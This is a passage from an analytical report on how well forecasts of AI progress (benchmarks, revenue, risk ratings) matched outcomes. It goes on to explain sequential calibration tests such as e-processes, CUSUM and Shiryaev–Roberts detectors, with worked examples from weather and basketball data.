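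| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

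(Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, and the share of ranges on that row may refer to the earlier figure.)

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast. If the medians were calibrated, each result had a 50% chance of being above, and if the results were also independent, the chance of at least four being above was

(5 + 1)/32 = 6/32 ≈ 19%

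This is weak evidence that the respondents underestimated AI. It is even weaker if the results tend to rise and fall together, which makes lopsided outcomes more common. Two of the four were only just above the median. The large miss was on Cybench, where some respondents had assumed companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tasks.

The accuracy of the median FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) records that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and that later forecasts were generally more bullish. The announcement raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 413 respondents, of whom 138 answered before the announcement and 275 answered after it. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% below the eventual result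 in the earlier group and about 10% above it in the later group. The combined median fell between these two medians and was within a point of the outcome.

Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 valid 80% ranges contained the result, close to what good calibration would produce. But the evidence about calibration is closer to that from five questions than from 684, because the ranges cover only five results and one surprising result can fall outside many respondents' ranges at once. The revenue figure, for example, fell outside 42% of respondents' ranges. Only about four in ten of those who answered each benchmark question gave a valid range.

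Respondents also gave probabilities for four changes in how OpenAI rated the dangers of its models. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, OpenAI rated these dangers as low, medium, high or critical.

| Area and change in risk level | Median probability | Outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | +0.40 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes | +0.70 |
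| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | +0.35 |
| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | Annulled | – |

If the forecasts were calibrated and the three outcomes independent, all three would happen 12% of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). The average residual is +0.48. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, so nobody knows what rating its models would have received. Counting the annulled persuasion question as a no lowers the average to +0.26, and counting it as a yes raises it to +0.51. The average is positive either way, but four questions are very few, and they measure the company's decisions about its ratings as well as its models' abilities. Epoch AI thinks respondents missed on chemical and biological risk mainly because they underestimated how much language models could help people with basic training.

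Even respondents who expected very rapid AI progress underestimated how fast the AI companies' revenue would grow, and they expected public concern to rise far more than it did. The survey's revenue figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but this explains only a small part of the revenue error. Epoch AI puts the companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling from that figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far short of the actual $30.4 billion.

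### Forecasts for 2026 that events have already overtaken

In the LEAP survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute soon reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, so the question will resolve at 33% or more. The score also matched the median forecast for the end of 2030, five years early.

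According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the test set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means that it solved five. Earlier models had solved at most one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, each one adds almost seven percentage points to the score. The median forecast was clearly too low, by about three problems, but this is one question, and measuring how surprised the panel should have been would also require the upper quantiles of its forecasts.

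The most recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 24 October 2026), covers several more of the panel's questions. It compares forecasts by LEAP's experts, superforecasters and public with results so far. Todd is a LEAP panellist. His figure for LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 is 53%, well above the institute's 33%, so the error has the same direction in both accounts but differs in size.

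| Quantity | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Most expected 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters expected $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most expected 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
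| FrontierMath score | Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |

His own FrontierMath forecast was more bullish than most, he writes, and still far too low. (The scores are not strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.)

Only one of these four deadlines had passed when Todd wrote, so the comparison is biased in the same way as other early results on questions with a deadline. Events can show that a forecast was too low before its deadline, but they can't show that it was too high until the deadline arrives. For example, Todd now suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 was too high. A review in early 2027 that included every question due by then would be a fairer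 test.

Todd also cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. An AI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take years. If the proof holds, the median was about 28 years too late. Judging the researchers' calibration would also require the probability they gave to success by 2026.

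### The pace of the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, with figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened. They expressed each result as a multiple of the predicted pace, so 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and by July they had raised that estimate to about 75% based on new data. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% from a later update by the project.

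The overall figure in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the 15 individual predictions. According to a footnote, 7 of these concerned computing power. A simple average gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to combine the results within each category first, because they regard computing power as less central to the pace of AI progress. This gave between 58% and 66%, which made their own scenario look less accurate.

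The individual results were mixed:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated the same benchmark.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's measure of the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the original forecasting model. Compared with the curve that the project first published, which contained an error, the pace was only 0.66.

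None of this measures calibration, because the scenario gives single values without probabilities. Todd notes that it represents its writers' most likely path, which came earlier than their median. Forecasters who think a long delay is more probable than an equally large advance should expect events to run behind their most likely path more often than ahead of it. A pace of 75% could therefore be consistent with calibrated beliefs.

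Progress looks slower still when measured by work inside companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Using data from OpenAI, he finds that the length of internal tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast would predict. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. METR's benchmark and OpenAI's internal tasks therefore measure different things, so a forecast can be too low for one and too high for the other.

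### What a record of drift would need

Most of these assessments look at one group of forecasters once. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, comes closer to a running record because it grades its own predictions each year. Of 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024, it counted 31 as hits, 8 as partly right and 20 as misses. Of the ten from 2025, 2 were hits, 5 were partly right and 3 were misses. The hit rate therefore fell from 53% to 20%, or from 59% to 45% if partly right predictions get half credit. If each 2025 prediction had a 53% chance of being a hit, there would be two hits or fewer only about 4% of the time. But the predictions have no probabilities attached, and the report's writers deliberately choose unlikely events, so bolder choices in 2025 could explain the fall.

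One-off checks on different groups cannot by themselves show drift in any of them. Benchmark forecasts were too low in the 2022 tournament, close to the outcomes in the AI Digest survey for 2025, and too low again in LEAP at the end of that year. A single panel with that record might have improved and then got worse, but these were three groups of people with different views of AI, answering questions about different benchmarks. Even within one group, whether forecasts were too high or too low depended on the quantity being forecast. The Metaculus forecasters were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power, and AI Digest's respondents were too low on revenue and too high on public concern.

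Detecting drift requires repeated probability forecasts from the same source, on similar questions that resolve soon enough for the forecasts to be checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate calibration records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets.

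## Testing calibration while results are still arriving

If a panel forecasts AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and adds new questions every quarter, results will soon arrive throughout the year. Its analyst will want to test calibration after each result, but repeating an ordinary test raises the rate of false alarms, as with the five-of-ten rule.

### Why repeated tests give false alarms

Suppose an analyst tests a perfectly calibrated panel's entire record at the 0.05 level after every new batch of results. The running total of residuals rises and falls randomly, so each additional test is another chance to find it at an extreme and wrongly reject calibration.

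Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of the problem in 1969. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives their figures for 5, 100 and 1,000 equally spaced looks. The figure for ten looks comes from McPherson's later work, described in the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
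|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | nearly 20% |
| 100 | 37.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% |

Ten tests on separate batches would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises more slowly when each test reuses the earlier results, but it never levels off. An analyst who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to find a "significant" departure from calibration eventually, even if the forecasts are well calibrated. The statistician Frank Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

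Repeated testing also produces more false positives when analysts compare two forecasters. Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated 600 yes/no questions answered by two equally good forecasters and applied a t-test to the difference in their Brier scores. Testing after 150, 300 and 450 questions as well as at the end raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 12%.

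If the analyst can plan the looks in advance, a stricter threshold solves the problem. McPherson found that for ten looks, a level of 1.07% at each look keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Medical trials use such corrections, and the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine planned five analyses. "Alpha spending" methods even let researchers change the number and timing of the looks, provided the data do not influence the decision to look. That condition is hard to meet when monitoring AI forecasts, because startling results prompt people to check. Monitoring also has no planned final look.

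### The hypothesis

A test that allows unlimited looks starts from an exact statement of calibration. For question t, with stated probability pₜ and outcome yₜ (1 for yes, 0 for no), the hypothesis is

E[yₜ | what people knew when the panel made the forecast] = pₜ, for every t

This means that, given everything known at the time, the outcome's expected value equals the stated probability. The expected residual on each question is therefore zero, whatever happened on earlier questions.

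This is stricter than agreement in a calibration table. Suppose a panel forecasts 30% on every question, but 50% of its benchmark questions resolve yes and only 10% of its questions about computing power do. With equal numbers of each, 30% of all the questions resolve yes and the table looks perfect. But the panel knew which questions were about benchmarks, so the hypothesis is false. A test will detect this only if it uses the category.

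The hypothesis can hold even if the questions differ, the world changes, and the panel changes its forecasts freely. But the simplest tests require each question to resolve before the panel answers the next one. With longer horizons, forecasts overlap, so their errors are not independent and the tests need adjusting.

### Betting against the forecaster

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such tests as a betting game. A forecaster announces probabilities and must accept a sceptic's bets at the corresponding odds. If the probabilities are right, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so a large profit for the sceptic is evidence that the probabilities are wrong.

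The sceptic needs an alternative probability q that may be closer to the truth than the stated p. For a stake of 1, the bet pays

- q/p if the event happens
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not.

If p is correct, the expected payout is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1, so the bet is fair. The payout is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

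Suppose the panel says 30% on each of a series of questions and the sceptic thinks 50% is more accurate. For each unit staked, a yes pays 0.5/0.3 = 5/3 and a no pays 0.5/0.7 = 5/7. The sceptic starts with 1 unit and stakes everything on each question in turn, so the payouts multiply.

| Question | Outcome | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.71 |
| 2 | No | 0.51 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.85 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.42 |
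| 5 | No | 1.01 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.69 |
| 7 | Yes | 2.81 |
| 8 | Yes | 4.69 |

The running product is an e-process, which means it remains a valid e-value whenever the analyst chooses to stop and look. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. The analyst can therefore keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5% by raising an alarm only when the product reaches 20.

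To see why, suppose the sceptic stops betting once their capital reaches 20. Because all the bets were fair, the expected final capital is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than one in twenty, those successes alone would make the expected capital greater than 1. The one-in-twenty limit applies to all the checks together, so the analyst can check after each result and continue for as long as necessary.

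In the example, 4.7 is well short of 20. Dividing one by the highest value so far gives a p-value that allows for repeated looks, here 0.21. An ordinary one-off test of five or more yeses in eight gives 0.058. Allowing for looks at any time makes the test less sensitive, and the loss is large with so few questions.

How long would an alarm take? If events that the panel puts at 30% really happen 50% of the time, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

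0.5 ln(5/3) + 0.5 ln(5/7) ≈ 0.087

per question. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, reaching 20 takes about 34 questions. A single test planned for exactly 34 questions, with an alarm if 16 or more events happen, would detect the error 70% of the time. The e-process detects it within 34 questions only 59% of the time, with a similar false-alarm rate of 2% to 3% up to that point. In return, half of its alarms come by question 28, and if there has been no alarm by question 34, the analyst can simply continue. Even with no end date, the false-alarm rate is only about 4%.

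### Choosing the alternative

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any alternative the analyst fixes before seeing the outcome, but detection speed depends heavily on that choice. The table gives the approximate number of questions needed to reach 20 when the panel forecasts 30%.

| True rate | Betting on 40% | Betting on 50% | Betting on 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 133 | about 1,200 | evidence shrinks |
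| 50% | 45 | 34 | no growth on average |
| 70% | 19 | 12 | 9 |

Betting too boldly is worse than betting too timidly. A sceptic who bets on 70% when the true rate is 50% makes no progress, even though the panel is off by 20 points. Betting on 40% takes 45 questions to detect the error, only 11 more than betting on the true rate. If the true rate is 20%, a sceptic who bets on 50% loses money and the panel's error goes unnoticed. A low e-value therefore doesn't prove that the panel is calibrated, since the sceptic may have made the wrong bets.

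When the direction of the error is unknown, the analyst can split the initial stake, betting half that the events will happen more often than forecast and half that they will happen less often. Ramdas and colleagues call this the method of mixtures. It works because an average of e-values is also an e-value, even when they come from the same data. The half that turns out to be right has to grow forty-fold instead of twenty-fold, which takes about eight more questions in the 50% example.

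Their other method, the plug-in method, estimates the alternative from past results and updates it after each one. With few results to go on, the first bets are little better than guesses, and the estimate can be dangerously extreme. If the first three results are all yes and the sceptic therefore bets on yes at 100%, a single no reduces the capital to zero, where it stays whatever the later results. Smoothing the estimate, for instance by adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the record, prevents this.

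Real panels give different probabilities to different questions, so a single alternative such as 50% won't work for all of them. One solution is to multiply the odds by a constant. A factor of 7/3 turns 30% into 50%, 10% into 21% and 80% into 90%. An analyst who suspects that a panel underestimates AI progress on all questions can use this method after coding every question so that yes means faster progress.

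An e-process that runs from the start of the record is also slow to detect miscalibration that begins late. While the panel is calibrated, a sceptic betting on 50% loses about 0.082 per question on the log scale, so after 100 questions the evidence has typically fallen to about 0.0003. If the true rate then becomes 50%, the evidence takes about 129 more questions to reach 20, instead of the 34 it would take without the earlier record. Such an e-process is good for testing whether a panel has been calibrated all along. Change detectors keep renewing the bets so that a long good record does not delay the alarm.

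### Tests for PIT values

If forecasts of benchmark scores and other quantities are calibrated, their PIT values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Arnold and colleagues test calibration by betting against that even spread. A sceptic chooses a curve over the range from 0 to 1 with a total area of 1 under it, and the bet pays the height of the curve at the next PIT value. If PIT values are evenly spread, the average payout equals the area under the curve, so the bet is fair.

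They take the curves from the beta family, which has two adjustable parameters:

f(z) = z^(a−1) (1 − z)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

B(a, b) is a constant that makes the area under the curve 1. Depending on a and b, the curve can slope up or down, or form a hump or a U. These are the histogram shapes that bias and intervals of the wrong width produce. Before each new result, the analyst finds the curve that best fits the earlier PIT values. Suppose these have been mostly high and the best fit is f(z) = 2z. A new PIT value of 0.8 then multiplies the evidence by 1.6, while one of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.6. The fit must use only past data, because a curve also fitted to the new value would be tall wherever that value fell, and the bet would no longer be fair. Arnold and colleagues place no bets on the first ten values because there is too little data to learn from.

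When a survey provides only quantiles, the analyst makes two bets, one that the lower ends of the PIT ranges are too high and one that the upper ends are too low, and then averages the two e-values.

Arnold and colleagues simulated series of 360 forecasts with various biases and errors in spread to compare how well the beta test and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, at the 0.05 level, detect faults. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was better at detecting bias, and the beta test was better at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow. But the beta test had the advantage of stopping as soon as the evidence reached 20. When they used only its value after the last forecast, it detected fewer faults than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

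AI forecasts offer much less data than these simulations. The Metaculus AI tournament produced 69 resolved questions in about four years, so a sceptic who needs the first ten to start learning would have had 59 left. With so few results, an analyst might do better to fix a plausible curve in advance, such as a gentle upward slope if earlier panels underestimated benchmark scores.

Forecasts for several benchmarks can also be tested together. In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) evaluate forecasts of wind speed across a grid. They summarise the wind speeds as a single number, such as the average over the grid, and test whether the forecasts of that number are calibrated. For AI, the number might be the average score across five benchmarks. The panel would have to forecast the scores jointly, because separate forecasts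 for each benchmark do not determine how widely the average can vary.

### What the weather forecasts revealed

Arnold and colleagues also applied e-values to temperature, wind and rain forecasts for 22 German weather stations from 2009 to March 2014. They had about 1,900 days of data per station, enough to replace the beta family with curves of any shape and reserve the first year for obtaining a reliable starting curve.

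On the island of Helgoland, temperatures were often higher than the day-ahead forecasts, but only from January to June. The evidence against the forecasts therefore grew in the first half of each year and stopped growing in the second. This pattern pointed to a fault in the forecasting model. The model had separate settings for April to September and October to March, so it could not capture a bias that ended in June.

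The wind forecasts for Schwerin were biased throughout, but the direction of the bias reversed at the end of 2011. Over the whole period the errors almost cancelled out, and the histogram of PIT values looked nearly flat. Yet the e-process had passed 10 million by the end of 2011. If the forecasts had been calibrated, the chance of it ever reaching that value would have been at most one in ten million. It then fell almost to zero because the curve fitted to the old bias was wrong for the new one.

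The fall at Schwerin is as informative as the rise. A sceptic who bets using the forecasts' past errors loses money when the forecasts become calibrated, but also when they become wrong in a new way. For example, a panel that underestimated benchmark scores for two years and then overcorrected would produce the same rise and fall. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to compare PIT values from before and after the peak.

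### Comparison with a rival forecast

A calibration test cannot show whether anyone could have done better. If a panel keeps forecasting 90% after its questions become harder, the test will eventually raise an alarm, but the cause could be careless forecasting or a change that nobody could have foreseen.

Comparing the panel with a rival on the same questions helps to separate these explanations. The rival could be a simple rule that extends the current trend, with a range of error so that it gives probabilities. The analyst has to record its forecasts at the same time as the panel's, or the rival will have the benefit of later news. Here are some invented Brier scores:

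| Period | Panel | Trend rule | Panel minus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Year 2, if the questions are harder | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Year 2, if the panel is forecasting worse | 0.24 | 0.12 | +0.12 |

The panel's score is the same in both versions of year 2, so only the rule's score shows that the panel failed to use available information.

Henzi and Ziegel turn this comparison into a bet. Suppose the panel's forecast is 30% and the trend rule's is 60%. The panel has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is below the midpoint of 45%, and the rule has the better one if it is above. The sceptic therefore bets against 45% instead of 30%. In their study of rain forecasts, Henzi and Ziegel set the alternative three-quarters of the way from one forecast to the other, which here is 52.5%. A yes multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.525/0.45 ≈ 1.17,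 and a no multiplies it by 0.475/0.55 ≈ 0.86. If the rule is right and 60% of such events happen, multiplying the money by 20 takes about 89 questions.

The hypothesis behind this bet is that the panel is at least as good as the rule on every question. Rejecting it shows only that the rule was better some of the time. In Henzi and Ziegel's rain forecasts for Brussels airport, two versions of a day-ahead model had average Brier scores of 0.117 and 0.118. An ordinary test of the average difference gave a p-value of 0.07, which is not significant, but the e-value exceeded 100. The results differ because the tests check different hypotheses. A small advantage that recurs in particular situations can be strong evidence against "never worse" while barely changing the average.

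When comparing a panel with a trend rule, the average difference in score is usually more interesting, since few people would expect either to score better every time. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, provide an e-process for this average and a range for it that holds at every look simultaneously. Their method requires bounded scores, such as the Brier score, but does not assume that the forecasters or the world stay the same.

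They tried it on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games. No AI panel will have that many resolved questions, so for AI forecasts the method can detect only large differences. Henzi and Ziegel likewise found that their e-values had less power than ordinary tests. The two kinds of test mostly agreed on the rain forecasts, but each airport had more than 1,000 days of data.

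Questions can become harder for one forecaster than for the other. A trend rule predicts steady growth well and sudden jumps badly, so a year of jumps may make a mediocre panel look good by comparison. If both fail to predict a jump, the difference in their scores may hardly change even though both are badly calibrated. The analyst therefore needs to run the calibration test as well as compare the scores.

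It also helps to compare the forecasts within one type of question, since the trend rule did well in the 2022 tournament partly because some quantities moved slowly. Henzi and Ziegel allow the analyst to bet only when some condition holds, provided the analyst can tell whether it holds when the forecasts are made. In a test of heavy rain warnings, for example, they counted only the days on which at least one of the two models put the chance at 50% or more. An analyst of AI forecasts could count only benchmark questions, or only questions on which the panel and the rule differ by at least ten percentage points. Selecting the results that surprised everyone would invalidate the test, because nobody could have identified them in advance.

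## Detecting the moment calibration changes

A test that runs from a panel's first forecast detects a late change slowly, because the sceptic must first win back what the bets lost while the panel was calibrated. In the running example, where the panel forecasts 30% and the sceptic bets on 50%, each question before the change adds nearly one question to the delay in detecting it. If the panel is calibrated for 1,000 questions and the true rate then moves to 50%, the test needs about 980 more questions to detect the change.

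### Two ways to renew the bet

A calibration test that works by betting against the forecasts can detect a later change faster if its stake is renewed. The oldest method that does this is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and factories still use to monitor production. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to probability forecasts.

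Let Lₙ be the payout on question n for each unit staked, here 5/3 for a yes and 5/7 for a no. The plain test multiplies the payouts together. CUSUM does the same but tops the sceptic's capital up to 1 before any question on which it would otherwise be lower:

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1), starting from M₀ = 0

However long the panel stays calibrated, the sceptic never starts a question with less than 1. The Shiryaev–Roberts method gives the sceptic one extra unit before every question, whether or not the earlier bets went well:

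Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0

Both formulas in effect run a separate test starting from each question. CUSUM keeps the largest of the test statistics, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds them up. The table shows both formulas applied to the eight outcomes from the running example.

| Question | Outcome | Plain test | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
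| 2 | No | 0.51 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.85 | 1.67 | 3.71 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.42 | 2.78 | 7.85 |
| 5 | No | 1.01 | 1.98 | 6.32 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.69 | 3.31 | 12.2 |
| 7 | Yes | 2.81 | 5.51 | 22.0 |
| 8 | Yes | 4.69 | 9.19 | 38.3 |

CUSUM last topped up the capital before question 3, so its final value of 9.2 reflects only the evidence from questions 3 to 8. If calibration changed, question 3 is the best guess for where the change began.

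The Shiryaev–Roberts value of 38.3 can't be judged against the plain test's threshold of 20, because the sceptic keeps adding new money. The sceptic has now put in eight units instead of one, so if the panel is calibrated, the expected value after eight questions is 8.

### E-detectors and the average run length

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, supply the theory for that threshold. An e-detector is a non-negative running statistic M that satisfies

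E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every stopping rule τ, as long as nothing has changed. In betting terms, the sceptic's expected money on stopping is at most the expected number of units put in. Shiryaev–Roberts meets this condition because each unit goes into fair bets and so has an expected final value of at most 1. CUSUM meets it too, because it is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts.

Suppose the analyst raises an alarm at the first question N on which M reaches 1/α. At that point M is at least 1/α, so

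1/α ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N]

The right-hand side is the average run length (ARL), the expected time to the first false alarm. A threshold of 1,000 therefore gives an ARL of at least 1,000 questions. (If there is some chance that the alarm never comes, the ARL is infinite and the claim holds anyway.)

This argument requires only that each bet be fair given everything known when the sceptic places it, so the outcomes need not be independent or follow the same distribution. An older method by Gary Lorden also starts a new test at every observation, but Lorden assumed independent, identically distributed data in his proof. Shin and his co-authors show that Lorden's method is a special case of an e-detector.

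Shiryaev–Roberts never raises its alarm later than CUSUM with the same threshold, so Shin and colleagues recommend it when the analyst knows little about how the data behave before a change. CUSUM with a threshold of 1/α is very cautious. In the running example, a threshold of 1,000 would give CUSUM an ARL of more than 10,000 questions.

An analyst who can simulate the unchanged process can lower the threshold. Simulating it is fairly easy for yes/no forecasts, because calibration fixes the probability of every outcome. Franck and colleagues recommend limits that vary from question to question so that the chance of a false alarm on the next question, given none so far, stays constant. *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (2021) argues for the same approach. Its abstract criticises fixed thresholds because some only loosely bound the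 expected run length and others rely on large-sample approximations that can be badly off in practice. But if an analyst simulates independent outcomes and the real ones tend to go the same way, false alarms will be more frequent than planned, whereas the 1/α threshold stays valid as long as the bets are fair.

### A demonstration on basketball scores

Shin and colleagues tried their method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team, using the points difference in every regular-season game from 2010–11 to 2017–18. The unchanged state was an average difference of −1 or worse, and they wanted to detect an improvement to better than +1. They made no assumption about the distribution of the scores except that no team would win by more than 80 points. This let them rescale each result to a number X between 0 and 1, on which −1 becomes m = 0.494. Their bets build on the payout

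L = 1 + λ(X/m − 1)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the money at risk. If the expected value of X is at most m, the expected payout is at most 1, whatever else is true of the scores.

The threshold was 1,000 games, or more than 12 seasons. Shiryaev–Roberts raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, late in the star player LeBron James's first season back with the team. CUSUM, with the same threshold, did not raise one until 6 February 2016. With only wins and losses as data, both methods signalled a change during the 2014–15 season.

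The team's scores varied too much from season to season for a simple model of its usual performance, and AI forecasts have the same problem. The method worked on this untidy data, but we can't measure how often it gives false alarms or how long it usually takes to detect a change from one team with one famous change.

The same payout works for PIT values, which also lie between 0 and 1. With m = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, it simplifies to 0.5 + z, where z is the PIT value. Its gentle upward slope suits a short record. The bet makes money if a panel keeps underestimating benchmark scores, but it can miss forecast intervals that are too wide or too narrow.

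### How long detection takes

A rule of thumb gives the detection delay:

delay ≈ ln(threshold) / average log-evidence per question after the change

In the running example this is 6.91/0.087, or about 79 questions for an ARL of 1,000. The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 26. The size of the change matters far more than the threshold. The table assumes a forecast of 30%, a threshold of 1,000 and a sceptic who happens to bet on the true new rate.

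| New true rate | Log-evidence per question | Delay by the rule of thumb | Closer estimate for Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.023 | 306 | about 120 |
| 50% | 0.087 | 79 | just under 50 |
| 70% | 0.339 | 20 | about 16 |

The rule describes a single bet that starts exactly when the change occurs. Shiryaev–Roberts adds up bets that start at many points near the change, so the sum reaches the threshold before any single bet would. The difference is greatest for small changes, when many starting points do almost equally well.

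Simulations by Shin and colleagues confirm that the rule can be much too pessimistic. They raised the true rate from 50% to 60% with a target ARL of 500, for which the rule gives a delay of 309. A CUSUM given the new rate and an exact threshold took 91 questions on average in the worst case. The slowest of the four methods they compared, which re-estimated the new rate at every step, took 124. Their Shiryaev–Roberts detector fell between these two, although it was not given the new rate and its threshold did not have to be set by simulation. For planning, they also prove an upper limit on the average delay when outcomes after the change are independent and follow one distribution. In the running example, this limit is about 104 questions.

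Few AI forecasting programmes produce that many results quickly. The Metaculus AI Progress tournament resolved 69 questions in about four years, or roughly 17 a year. At that rate, 79 questions would take more than four and a half years, and 50 would take about three. The AI Digest survey for 2025 produced ten scorable results. The hypothetical panel with 200 questions a year would detect a 20-point shift within three to five months, but would need more than half a year to detect a 10-point shift.

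An ARL of 1,000 questions may also be stricter than a small programme needs. At 17 questions a year, the first false alarm would come after 59 years on average. Under the rule of thumb, an ARL of 100 would shorten the detection delay by about 26 questions, or a year and a half, but the first false alarm would come after six years on average. That trade-off seems reasonable for a panel whose forecasts inform safety plans, if a false alarm leads only to a review.

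### A long average wait or a small chance of ever being wrong

A detector of this kind will eventually raise a false alarm, and even with an ARL of 1,000 it may do so early. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) gives an upper bound of m/A on the chance of a false alarm within the first m questions, where A is the detector's threshold. For a threshold of 1,000, that chance is at most 5% over the first 50 questions and 20% over the first 200.

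The stricter alternative is to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. Chu, Stinchcombe and White took this approach in 1996 to check whether an economic model still fitted as new data arrived. The plain e-process with a threshold of 20 also limits this probability, but it has the weakness described at the start of this section.

A better way to obtain the same guarantee is to give the sceptic a single unit of money in instalments, instead of a new unit before every question. For example, the sceptic could receive 1/2 before the first question, 1/6 before the second, and 1/(n(n + 1)) before question n. These instalments never add up to more than 1, so the chance that the sceptic's total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. But late instalments are tiny and have to grow enormously to reach 20. The table gives the approximate number of questions from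 the change to the alarm in the running example, all calculated with the rule of thumb.

| Calibrated questions before the change | Plain test, 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Instalments, same guarantee | Shiryaev–Roberts, ARL of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 42 | 79 |
| 200 | 223 | 156 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 978 | 193 | 79 |

The delay with instalments grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and Saha and Ramdas find the same extra delay in their own method. This delay has no upper limit, so a programme that runs for decades would gradually become slower to detect drift.

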